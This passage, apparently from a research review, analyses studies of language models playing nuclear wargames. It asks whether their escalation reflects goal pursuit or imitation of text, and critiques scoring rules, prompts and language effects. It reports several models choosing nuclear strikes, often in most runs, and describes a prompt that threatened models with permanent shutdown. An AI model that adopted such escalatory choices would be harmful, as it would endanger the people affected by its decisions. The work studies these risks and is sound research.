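Suppose a player can negotiate, launch a conventional strike or launch a nuclear strike. An imitator would choose these with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their payoffs are 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the formula multiplies 0.70 by exp(0), 0.25 by exp(1) and 0.05 by exp(2), which gives about 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 1.75, gives the probabilities in the second row of the table.

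| Player | Negotiate | Conventional strike | Nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| λ = 1, nuclear payoff 2 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| λ = 0.25, nuclear payoff 2 | 0.4% | 8% | 91% |
| λ = 1, nuclear payoff −2 | 50% | 49% | 0.5% |

The player with λ = 1 acts somewhat less like a human to raise its expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.81. The player with λ = 0.25 puts much less weight on imitation and launches a nuclear strike about nine times in ten, although the imitator would rarely do so.

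Suppose a researcher knows only that a model launches a nuclear strike in 21 per cent of games. The model could be the player with λ = 1. It could also be a pure imitator with τ = 0.21 for a nuclear strike, which learned from more warlike text and whose choices don't depend on payoffs. Running the same game thousands more times would give a more precise estimate of the rate, but wouldn't show which kind of model it is. For any set of choices and any value of λ, some imitation policy would produce those choices.

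Changing the payoffs makes the two players behave differently. If the payoff of a nuclear strike is changed to −2, the player with λ = 1 launches one about 0.5 per cent of the time, while the pure imitator still does so 21 per cent of the time. Thirty games would usually be enough to tell them apart. In that many games, the imitator would launch about six nuclear strikes on average and have less than a one in a thousand chance of launching none, whereas the other player would have about an 86 per cent chance of launching none.

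### Five tests

The example suggests a general method of changing either the payoffs or the imitator's habits while leaving the other unchanged. The table shows the results to expect from five such tests, both for a player pursuing victory and for an imitator with fixed habits.

| Test | Player pursuing victory | Imitator with fixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payoffs, keep the wording | Switches to whatever now wins | Makes its usual choices |
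| Change the wording, keep the payoffs | Makes the same choices | Follows the new story |
| Remove the goal | Stops seeking victory if the goal came from its instructions | Continues the scene much as before |
| Rename the actions | Makes the same choices | Loses habits tied to the old names |
| Use unfamiliar rules | Looks for a new plan | Falls back on a familiar one |

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the payoffs of well-known experiments so that the familiar behaviour was no longer advantageous. One was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split 100 points and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Bin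 Tareaf presented twelve models with the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both sets of rules. Only the one model trained to reason set its threshold, the lowest offer it would accept, where the new payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never developed one.

A payoff test should change which action is best, as this one did, and not just the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in the worked example by four has the same effect as cutting λ from 1 to 0.25, so nuclear strikes rise from 21 to 91 per cent, but a player that cared only about payoffs wouldn't change its behaviour. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tried this with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate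 than if both defect. They multiplied all the penalties by constants from 0.01 to 1,000, and five commercial models changed how often they cooperated, often in opposite directions. Higher stakes alone don't easily explain this, which suggests that the models were also reacting to the numbers as text.

For the wording test, researchers need to know that two descriptions contain the same game. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equivalent if each action in one matches exactly one action in the other and every combination of actions gives the players the same payoffs. The paper reanalyses published results in which GPT-4, now long out of date, played a prisoner's dilemma 300 times as a business meeting and 300 times as a conversation between friends. The model never cooperated in the business meeting and cooperated about 99 per cent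 of the time with friends. GPT-4 might reasonably have expected a friend to cooperate, but defecting would still have given it a higher payoff, so a player pursuing its own payoff had no reason to change its choice.

Models look more self-interested when they are given no story. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with only the payoffs, and they defected about 91 per cent of the time on average. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In this game at least, most of the models could find the self-interested move, and a story could lead them to choose differently.

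Small changes in wording can also have large effects on escalation. Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, though the prompt was already in English. In the version where the model was already winning, launches rose from 40 to 93 per cent. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland and found that language priming eight models for coercion raised their rate of escalation from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. This result is more ambiguous, since a player might take coercive language as a hint about what its government wants.

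When a game is reworded, unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence than a change. In Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' analysis, GPT-3.5 was steadier than GPT-4 mainly because it rarely cooperated in either story, and a model that ignored the game entirely would be even steadier. Averages can also hide a change. When *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a game about contributing to a shared fund as a community project, the share of free riders among the players run by o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 69 to 46 per cent, although the paper reported that the models' core behaviour stayed the same.

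League and Dawson have proposed a version of the goal test. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model, with players that either set their own goals or receive them from the game. Because a menu of actions might also encourage escalation, some players would choose from a menu and others would write their moves freely. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

However, deleting the goal from a briefing may also make it resemble a different kind of document. Replacing victory with another goal, such as keeping casualties low, would preserve more of the original style. Removing every trace of a goal is also difficult. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave models a list of possible earnings without asking them to earn as much as possible, and the models still responded to their own earnings.

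*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports the clearest result from renaming. Three older open models cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when asked for an immediate answer, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They continued to cooperate when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs, but they no longer cooperated in every round when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels.

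Neutral labels can introduce other biases. In Foster's experiment, when the payoffs favoured neither option, the model Gemma 4 chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each option first equally often, so the overall result was an even split that looked like random choice. In a wargame, renaming a nuclear strike "Option K" would also hide the deaths it causes, and those deaths might matter even to a player trying to win, so the researchers would have to describe the same consequences under both names.

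The test with unfamiliar rules comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which gave models altered versions of tasks they did well, such as arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. The models usually did better than chance but much worse than on the ordinary versions, as one would expect if they relied partly on procedures for familiar cases. League and Dawson suspect similar recitation in their Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game. A wargame could apply the test by awarding victory to the side with less territory.

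Failure in an unfamiliar game doesn't prove that a model has no goal, because it may lack the skill to achieve it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested models on 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels. The best model came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of them, and another never did. Removing familiar words had weakened a habit, but it didn't show that the models were capable strategists.

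### An imitator of strategists

A good imitator would adapt its moves to the situation. The generals and game players in its training text usually avoid moves that would clearly lose, so a model that predicts them well will avoid such moves too. In the formula, τ depends on everything in the prompt, including the payoffs.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) illustrates this possibility by using piKL with different values of λ to model human players of different skill. Suppose human strategists behave like the player with λ = 1 in the worked example. A perfect imitator of them would launch a nuclear strike 21 per cent of the time when the strike's payoff was 2 and 0.5 per cent of the time when it was −2, so the payoff test could not distinguish the imitator from the strategists.

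In Foster's main experiment, two players each chose between two options. One player, called Row, did better when their choices matched, and the other did better when they differed. Foster raised Row's prize for one of the matches from two to four and then eight times a base amount, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In equilibrium, Row should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent's prizes haven't changed and the opponent could exploit any other pattern. But at the highest prize, six models that reasoned before answering chose the option with the larger prize 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, people did so 96 per cent of the time. The models could have been pursuing the larger prize themselves or imitating people who pursue it.

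Results that match textbook game theory may also reflect imitation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), 65 per cent of the standard games ended in war. This rose to 100 per cent when the players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, and fell to 42.5 per cent when they could communicate. Players pursuing their own payoffs might behave this way, but models could also have learned the pattern from game theory texts, which teach that a known ending undermines cooperation and that communication can help it.

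The goal test doesn't answer the objection either. If the briefing asked for few casualties instead of victory, a model that imitated staff officers would write the kind of plan officers write when given that order.

The wording test is more useful, because a president in a thriller and the winner of a board game might respond differently to the same payoffs. An imitator's choices should therefore change with the genre of the description. A player that cares only about victory should make the same choices, as long as the wording reveals nothing new about the game. Renaming the actions is a similar test. If a strategy disappears when the word "nuclear" is removed but the stated consequences stay the same, it depended on the word. The result is less conclusive if the strategy survives, because the model might be imitating the same shrewd commander under every description.

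Unfamiliar rules are harder for an imitator because the model can't simply reproduce what a strategist did in a situation nobody has written about. It has to work out which move would serve the strategist's objective. Games in which people reliably make mistakes are also useful, since an accurate imitator should make those mistakes too. Jacob and colleagues note that programs trained only to imitate expert players tend to be weaker than the experts, so a model that consistently outplayed people under new rules would be difficult to explain as a copy of them. It might still be portraying a character more brilliant than any real strategist, as the prediction orthogonality thesis allows. But if the model still found winning moves whatever the payoffs, wording and rules, its play would be goal-directed by definition, and the remaining question would be whether the goal belonged to the model or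 the character.

Researchers can also detect an imitator of strategists by combining the payoff and wording tests. Under the formula, raising the payoff of a nuclear strike by 4 when λ = 1 multiplies the odds of choosing it over negotiation by exp(4), or about 55. This factor doesn't depend on the imitation policy, so a player whose λ and payoffs don't vary with the story should respond equally strongly in every story. An imitator might respond strongly when the story features a careful diplomat and hardly at all when it features a vengeful general.

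Touchent's figures allow a rough check. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 28 of 30 runs when the sides were level and 29 of 30 when it was losing, so the odds of a launch approximately doubled. In Japanese, it launched in 5 of 30 runs when the sides were level and 27 of 30 when it was losing, so the odds rose by a factor of 45. A constant extra reluctance to launch in Japanese wouldn't explain this difference, because it would lower the odds by the same factor in both situations. The model looks more like an imitator whose character changes with the language. However, the English figure is very imprecise because almost every run ended in a launch. One fewer launch when the model was losing would have made the odds the same in both situations, and one more would have made the increase infinite.

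## How do a game's rules and stated objectives affect escalation?

A payoff test only works if researchers know what the players are trying to achieve, and a wargame can give players several objectives at once. These objectives can come from an explicit instruction, a role description, the scoring rule or the list of available actions.

Instructions are the easiest influence on escalation to recognise. For example, League and Dawson told one side in their wargame to resolve a dispute on its own terms.

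A role description sets objectives less directly. Rivera and colleagues gave every player a paragraph about the aims of each of the eight nations, followed by ratings out of ten, but didn't order any nation to defeat the others. Orange, an authoritarian state, was rated 10 for both aggression and willingness to use force, and aimed to regain its historic borders "by all available means". Purple was rated 2 for aggression and aimed to promote peace. Even the name of a real country can work as a role description. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers by hand, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

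A game's scoring rule determines who wins, even if the players don't know the rule. Rivera and colleagues' game had no winner. The researchers calculated escalation scores but never showed the players how severe each action was supposed to be.

A menu of actions limits what players can do, and its wording can suggest what each action is good for. Rivera and colleagues write in their menu that a full nuclear attack causes catastrophic damage and ends the relationship with the target, but "can lead to territorial expansion". They don't mention retaliation in the description. The wording links the most severe action available to Orange with that country's main aim, which is to expand its territory.

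These objectives can conflict. A model might play a cautious president in a game that rewards only territory. If it holds back and loses, it may have failed at winning territory or succeeded at staying in role.

### Payne's territory rule

Payne tracked territory as a single balance, which started at zero or slightly against one side. After each turn, the balance moved towards the player that took the more severe action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions on the escalation ladder. A player won outright when the balance reached 5 in its favour, which happened in 86 per cent of the games.

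The rule can be written as

ΔT = k·(a − b)

where ΔT is the territory a player gains, a is the value of its own action, b is the value of its opponent's action, and k is the rate of exchange. Payne describes the rule in words and gives no figure for k. The example below assumes that a gap of 200 moves the balance by one point.

Suppose State Beta launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a value of 80. The table shows how State Alpha's choice would change its territory.

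| Alpha's action | Value | Change in Alpha's territory |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a ceasefire | −15 | −0.48 |
| Return forces to their pre-crisis positions | 0 | −0.40 |
| Launch a similar assault | 80 | 0 |
| Wage all-out conventional war | 100 | +0.10 |
| Threaten Beta's forces with nuclear weapons | 350 | +1.35 |
| Use a tactical nuclear weapon | 450 | +1.85 |
| Attack Beta's capital and cities | 1,000 | +4.60 |

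The spacing of the ladder strongly favours nuclear options. The 20 non-nuclear options all lie between −95 and 100, while the ten nuclear ones run from 125 to 1,000. Against Beta's assault, a tactical nuclear strike gains 18.5 times as much territory as all-out conventional war, whatever the value of k. The table leaves out a further advantage that Payne gave to nuclear weapons used against conventional forces.

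These rules matter most just before a deadline. If Alpha were one point behind on the last turn and expected another conventional assault, no conventional action could put it ahead, but a nuclear threat could. In a deadline game quoted in *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2 reasoned, sensibly under these rules, that conventional options alone were unlikely to produce "a reliable territorial reversal".

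The players saw descriptions of the actions but not their values. They also saw the actions and outcomes of earlier turns, so they could have worked out that severe actions gained territory. A goal-directed player would choose more severe actions as it learned this, while an imitator might escalate from the first turn because of the briefing.

Another rule lowered the score for threats against cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The two most severe threats have values of 850 and 950, but Payne scored them as 350 before then. In the example, threatening Beta's cities would gain 1.35 points before any nuclear use and 3.85 afterwards. Payne intended the rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and using nuclear weapons. It also gave a player who understood it a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first, because that made later threats much more valuable.

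Escalation increased both sides' losses in combat, because losses depended on the average severity of the two players' actions. Weaker forces generally lost more. If both players used tactical nuclear weapons, each lost roughly 23 per cent of its conventional forces that turn. If both launched all-out nuclear attacks, each lost 70 per cent and the game ended in mutual destruction. But losing forces did not itself count as losing the game, and deaths did not affect the score, so a player who won in three turns had little reason to care how much of its army remained.

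The score therefore measured which side had acted more severely, not which had suffered more. An attack on the enemy's capital gained very little if the enemy issued a final nuclear warning on the same turn, because the gap in severity was only 50, compared with 370 for a tactical strike on an army fighting conventionally.

These rules also make some of Payne's broader conclusions less surprising. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne concludes that nuclear weapons were useful for taking territory but not for deterring opponents. Their usefulness for taking territory follows from the scoring rule. Payne also argues that GPT-5.2's failure to win any open-ended game against another model confirms the political scientist John Mearsheimer's prediction that restrained states will be exploited. But any player who repeatedly acts less severely than its opponent will lose this game, so the result is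 weak evidence about whether restraint fails in real crises.

### Could a concession ever pay?

On any one turn, a concession always gained less territory than a conventional attack. Matching an opponent's concession gained no territory, because equal actions left the balance unchanged. The rules included no peace settlement that both sides could count as a success. A player could propose a ceasefire, but the scoring treated the proposal only as an action worth −15.

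A concession could still help a player win if it changed what the opponent did next. Suppose Alpha loses 0.48 points by proposing a ceasefire while Beta attacks conventionally. Beta would otherwise have used a tactical nuclear weapon on the next turn, but the proposal leads it to launch another conventional attack instead. Alpha can then gain 1.85 points with a tactical nuclear strike, which Beta's own strike would have cancelled out had Alpha not made the concession. Alpha ends up 1.37 points better off than if it had matched Beta on both turns, but only because it used the ceasefire proposal to catch Beta off guard.

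Something similar happened in one of Payne's games, though without a formal concession. Claude began a first-strike scenario by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, despite being urged in its briefing to attack first. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually increased the pressure and won outright.

A player with a comfortable lead could also concede something near a deadline and still be likely to win. The concession wouldn't improve its chances of winning, but a player that cared about avoiding nuclear war as well as winning might make it anyway.

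The scoring rule therefore helps explain why the models would make few concessions, but it doesn't explain well why they made none. Under the assumed rate, proposing a ceasefire would have lost them only 0.075 points more than returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they were willing to do. That difference is 1.5 per cent of the territory needed to win. The models couldn't see these numbers, so they may have overestimated the loss, or they may have been responding to the briefings' warnings about weakness.

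A revised game could help separate these explanations. If players knew that both sides would score well by withdrawing together, a goal-directed player should become much more willing to concede. A model that still refused would probably be responding to the language of weakness and resolve.

### Different models under the same rules

Payne anticipates the criticism that the game's Cold War setting pushed the models towards familiar behaviour, and responds that each model kept its characteristic style whichever state it played. The models also behaved very differently from one another despite receiving the same descriptions, which Payne says wouldn't happen if the setting determined their actions. Payne also argues that imitating the Cold War should have led to careful crisis management, since no Cold War crisis ended in nuclear war.

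The differences between models are good evidence that the rules alone didn't determine how they played. But Payne used the same territory rule in every game, so these differences don't show how much the rules contributed, or whether a different territory rule would have changed how the models played.

The objectives were also less clear than the scoring rule suggests. Payne assumes that a player would want to keep its state secure, perhaps by gaining power or territory, but notes that the code doesn't make this explicit. In the open-ended games, the briefings stressed reputation and the dangers of backing down. GPT-5.2 described its objective in one of them as preserving the alliance's credibility while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". The briefing for the mineral dispute, however, made territory the explicit condition for winning. GPT-5.2 may therefore have changed its behaviour under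 deadlines partly because its objective was clearer.

The briefings may also have affected how far GPT-5.2 escalated. In its two games over minerals, where the briefing didn't mention nuclear weapons, it peaked at 450 and 725. In its two first-strike games, where the briefing called for nuclear action, it peaked at 950 and 1,000, although an accident caused the final step to 1,000. The difference is hard to attribute to the deadline, since both scenarios had a 15-turn deadline, but two games of each type are too few to establish a pattern.

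Other instructions may have contributed to escalation. In a game against itself, Claude justified threatening the enemy's cities by citing its role as the aggressor and an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again". That quotation doesn't appear in the scenario text Payne published, so either the players received further instructions or Claude invented it.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* comes closer to a controlled test, because it changed the rules while keeping the same four models. On each turn, the players could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and finally doing nothing while the opponent attacked. Each model played 20 games under each of four sets of rules.

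Adding a third player raised the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 81.3 per cent. Every game had a limit of ten turns, whether or not the players were told about it. When both players in two-player games were told, every game ended in war. Most of these wars began on the first turn, which suggests that the models weren't simply waiting until the opponent had no time left to retaliate.

The models still differed greatly, with 96.3 per cent of GPT-5's games ending in war across all the rules, compared with 32.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet's. But while none of Sonnet's 20 ordinary games ended in war, all 20 of the games in which it knew when play would end did. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* supports part of Payne's reply, since models can behave differently under the same rules, but it also shows that one rule change can eliminate those differences. It is uncertain how well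 this carries over to wargames, because the players had only two actions and couldn't make a limited threat or offer a compromise.

### When players set their own goals

League and Dawson changed the objective in a setting more like a conventional wargame. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a military crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own agendas and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

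League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the military balance slightly in its favour. The players again found a way out of the dispute, this time without the demonstrations. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

This sequence suggests that an objective can matter more than additional weapons. It also shows that models can resort to nuclear weapons even when these aren't listed as an option. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They don't report how many runs ended in nuclear use or name the model, so readers can't estimate the size of the effect or how much of it might be due to chance.

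Even if the effect is real, the instruction to resolve the dispute "on its terms" did more than give Red a goal. It left little room for compromise and sounds like an ultimatum. Red might have used nuclear weapons because it couldn't otherwise achieve its goal, or because it was imitating stories about leaders who demand total victory, which often end badly. A useful control would tell Red to resolve the dispute on terms both countries could accept, which is still an explicit goal but not an aggressive one.

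League and Dawson acknowledge that their game differed from Payne's in two main ways, the lack of specified goals and the free-form moves, and that they don't know which mattered. The briefings in Payne's open-ended games didn't set a winning condition like the one in the mineral dispute, but at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use in eight of the nine games. Severe escalation therefore didn't require an explicit order to win, although those briefings put heavy pressure on the players to look strong.

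The experiment League and Dawson propose would vary the two differences separately, which gives four conditions.

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Menu of actions | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

If goals cause escalation, it should be more severe in conditions 2 and 4 than in 1 and 3. If menus cause it, it should be more severe in conditions 3 and 4 than in 1 and 2. If escalation requires both, only condition 4 should stand out. If it is equally severe in all four, the cause is probably the model, its training text or some other feature of the scenario.

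Suppose League and Dawson ran 75 games in each of the four conditions and recorded whether each game turned nuclear. Comparing the 150 games with a set goal to the 150 without one would usually detect a difference of about 16 percentage points. To detect as reliably that goals had a larger effect with a menu than without one, the two effects would have to differ by about twice that much.

The experiment wouldn't settle the disagreement with Payne or with Panda and Reddie, because it would use only one model. A large effect of goals would show that the game matters for that model, but another model might respond differently. Both models might also have learned from their training text that leaders with ambitious goals escalate. League and Dawson leave comparisons between models for a later study.

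When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to the menu of options for a sample of their questions, the models used it to propose 40 alternatives across all four nuclear topics. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these to the option the same model had usually chosen before. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. Only one of the 40 included a nuclear element. The original menu may have pushed the models slightly towards force, but most of the alternatives were versions of what they had already recommended. These were single decisions, and a small push could have a larger effect if repeated over a long game.

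### Removing the goals

Rivera and colleagues made seven changes to their prompts and ran each version ten times with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. One change removed the nations' goals but kept their history. Another told the models that they were free to choose any action. Neither significantly changed any model's average escalation score.

This is less at odds with League and Dawson than it first seems, because removing the goals did significantly reduce the share of violent and nuclear actions that GPT-3.5 chose. It had no significant effect on severe actions by GPT-4 or Claude 2, which rarely took them anyway.

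The average score is a poor measure of rare violence. GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 points per nation per turn in the original games from the neutral start. Each simulation contained an average of 11.4 violent actions, worth 28 points each, and 1.2 nuclear actions, worth 60 each. Spread across eight nations and 14 turns, these actions contributed only about 3.5 of the 20.9 points. Much of the rest came from milder but far more common actions, such as military exercises. The average had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so even eliminating all the violence might not have produced a statistically significant change.

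Rivera and colleagues also removed goals of different kinds, including Orange's ambition to expand and Purple's commitment to promoting peace. If removing the first reduced escalation and removing the second increased it, the effects could partly cancel out in an average over all eight nations. League and Dawson, by contrast, gave one side a single demanding goal. It would be better to compare each nation's behaviour separately, with and without its goal.

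Two of the other changes altered the apparent stakes. In one, the prompt warned the models that they would be permanently shut down if another nation hit them with a nuclear strike. The average scores didn't change significantly, though a goal of survival might have made a model either more cautious or more likely to attack first. In the other, the prompt assured the models that the game was a simulation with no effect on human lives. GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer severe actions as a result, even though the assurance might have been expected to make it more reckless. The evidence for this reduction is weaker than the evidence for an effect from removing its goals.

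Rivera and colleagues call these tests limited and say they didn't sufficiently study players without conflicting goals. The models are also several generations old. The results give reason to doubt that goals explain all escalation, but they don't show that goals are unimportant.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

If instructions can increase escalation, they should also be able to reduce it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this using Rivera and colleagues' game. They ran ten simulations for each version of the prompt, all from the neutral starting point and with a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

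Under the original prompt, the players had to write private thoughts about their situation before acting. In one version, Elbaum and Panter asked instead for a strategy to balance the nation's objectives against the risk of provoking an unwanted response. In another, they asked for de-escalation strategies that would reduce risk. In a third, they kept the original instruction and added a 50-word summary of research on how conflicts escalate.

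| Prompt | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research | Not given | 8% |
| Balance objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation prompt also cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent, and the model took no nuclear actions. Under the original prompt, it averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation in each simulation, or a total of about two nuclear actions for every three simulations.

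The summary of research probably made little difference because it didn't include any instructions for the players. It explained, for example, that an adversary might misinterpret their actions, but left them to decide whether to avoid this. The de-escalation prompt was written as if they already wanted to reduce risk, which in effect gave them a new objective.

The lower escalation scores could have come from either a player pursuing the stated objective or an imitator. The prompt made the model write about de-escalation immediately before choosing its actions, and an imitator would tend to continue such a passage with something peaceful. Rivera and colleagues' other starting scenarios would provide a better test, because a nation that has just been invaded may need to combine restraint with a credible defence. A player trying to lower risk should adapt to that situation, while an imitator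 might make much the same peaceful gestures as before.

Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01. A lower temperature makes the most likely words even more likely. The average score fell by 48 per cent, although the objectives, scoring and menu stayed the same. If escalation had been the model's preferred strategy, lower randomness should have made it escalate more consistently. The result suggests that many of its severe actions were unlikely choices produced by random sampling.

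Elbaum and Panter argue that their methods make it premature to call for restricting language models in national security. They regard Mistral as a hard test because it is small and its developers did relatively little to make it safe. But its original escalation score of 6.37 was lower than those of GPT-4 (9.8) and GPT-3.5 (20.9) in Rivera and colleagues' neutral games. If the scores are comparable, Mistral was an easier test than Elbaum and Panter expected, and its results may not carry over to models that escalate more.

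The results also don't show whether the calmer players were better strategists because, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, the game measures escalation but not whether nations achieve their objectives. A nation could get a low escalation score by skilfully avoiding an unnecessary war or by abandoning what it was supposed to protect.

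## How much of the behaviour comes from patterns in text?

The players in Elbaum and Panter's experiment may have become calmer just because writing about de-escalation tends to lead to peaceful moves. The clearest recorded example of imitation is GPT-4-Base, the base model in Rivera and colleagues' wargame. The prompt asked every player to write its private thoughts before each move, as part of its strategic planning. The table shows some of GPT-4-Base's answers and the moves that followed.

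| Private thoughts | Moves that followed |
|---|---|
| The opening text of *Star Wars* | Orange sought a defence agreement and peace talks with Blue |
| The prompt's own request for private thoughts, copied out | Green waited |
| "blahblah blahblah blah" | Blue built up its military and suggested working with Purple |
| "N/A" | Blue attacked White and reduced its own forces |
| "I just want to have peace in the world." | A full nuclear attack |

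Most of these make some sense as continuations of a text. The prompt was about rival powers, some with nuclear weapons, and the *Star Wars* text is about a civil war and a weapon that can destroy a planet. Training a model only to predict text doesn't favour a staff officer's memo over a film script if both seem to fit. In another answer, GPT-4-Base addressed its plan to Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*. The plan was to increase tensions with Purple, but the model then turned to international arbitration with Purple and messaged the world about peace.

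Rivera and colleagues note that such reasons are probably just token prediction and don't accurately explain the moves. At the very least, these answers show that a model can make legal moves, including a nuclear attack, without writing anything like a plan.

Much of GPT-4-Base's nuclear use may reflect a menu that listed nuclear strikes alongside trade agreements, so these strikes don't show that the model was drawn to war. It spread its choices across the menu much more evenly than the other models did. Two of the 27 options were nuclear, so a player choosing at random would pick one of them 7.4 per cent of the time. From the neutral start, nuclear strikes made up 7.1 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions. This comparison is rough, because nations without nuclear weapons couldn't launch any, and because the model wasn't choosing entirely at random. It picked the four violent conventional options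 5.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.8 per cent for a random player.

These results don't carry over directly to tuned models. Developers train those models to follow instructions, so a request for private thoughts usually produces an assessment of the situation. Some of GPT-4-Base's strange behaviour probably came from a prompt that required a specific answer format, which the model had never learned to follow. A fairer test might give a base model the minutes of a war cabinet to continue. Rivera and colleagues chose these examples because they were strange, and don't report how common such answers were.

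The tuned models' reasons sound much more strategic. GPT-3.5, playing Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple as a way to eliminate Purple's new nuclear weapons and establish Red's dominance in the region. But a model that has learned to write like a strategist would produce such a justification whether or not the move was part of a plan. Tuning removes the *Star Wars* quotations, but it may leave a subtler kind of imitation.

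### Is the strategic literature too warlike?

If tuned models imitate strategists, they may pick up the preoccupation with threats and resolve that Panda and Reddie see in classic authors such as Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn, Bernard Brodie and Robert Jervis. Surveys and wargames add to the imbalance because they tend to study situations where leaders are already considering nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie find relatively little writing on how to keep an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or how to end a nuclear war after a few strikes. They encourage strategists to write more about both, partly because future models will learn from that writing.

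Rivera and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2024 that research on international relations might have biased the models because it mostly analyses how nations escalate, but they said this needed testing. Neither they nor Panda and Reddie measured how much of the literature is about escalation, or compared models trained on different selections of it. Outsiders can't easily do so for commercial models because the developers don't publish the training text.

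The argument has some indirect support. League and Dawson cite a study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which found that language models prompted in the language of a country where the state controls the press give answers more favourable to that country's government. This suggests that bias in the available text can affect a model's answers, but it doesn't show that books about deterrence make models launch missiles.

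Strategic theory, however, is surely a tiny part of the models' training text, which also includes histories of crises that ended peacefully, and novels and memoirs about the horrors of nuclear war. If strategic writing were the main cause of escalation, models should escalate most when prompts resemble it. But they launched far more readily in Touchent's board game than in Jensen and colleagues' policy scenarios. The rewards for launching also differed, so this comparison is far from conclusive.

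Training text could also affect a game through the roles that models play. But in Rivera and colleagues' wargame, each model chose a fairly similar mix of actions whichever nation it controlled, except that Blue, Orange, Purple and Red tended to take more of the most severe actions. In its description, Purple promotes peace, but its relations with Orange are at an all-time low. The models may have been continuing the story of that feud, or protecting Purple from a dangerous neighbour.

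Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a small open base model, one on writing about coercion and the other on an equal amount of writing about ending wars. If Panda and Reddie are right, the first copy should escalate more in the same wargame. Until someone runs such a test, the best available substitute is to change the language of the prompt, because a model has learned from different texts in each language.

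### The same decision in four languages

Touchent gave nine models the nuclear decision described earlier in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. Each model made the decision 30 times in each language for each of the three situations. The options ran from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch a nuclear strike), and the opponent couldn't go above 8. The rules, scores and history were the same in every language, so only the language changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched at these rates:

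| Situation | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Using Japanese instead of English made little difference when Sonnet was losing and a large difference otherwise. The other two Claude models were also more restrained in Japanese. When they were level or winning, the three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 English runs and five times in 180 Japanese ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was losing, its launch rate fell from 90 per cent in English to 43 per cent in Japanese. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning, it launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese ones, but it always launched when it was losing or level.

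Using languages other than English didn't consistently make the models more careful. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was winning, it launched in every French and Portuguese run. When the sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but launched in 30 per cent of Portuguese runs.

The remaining five models launched in most runs whatever the language. Across the three situations and four languages, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3 launched at least 93 per cent of the time, Qwen3-Max at least 87 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 at least 83 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest rate was 68 per cent, in French when it was winning.

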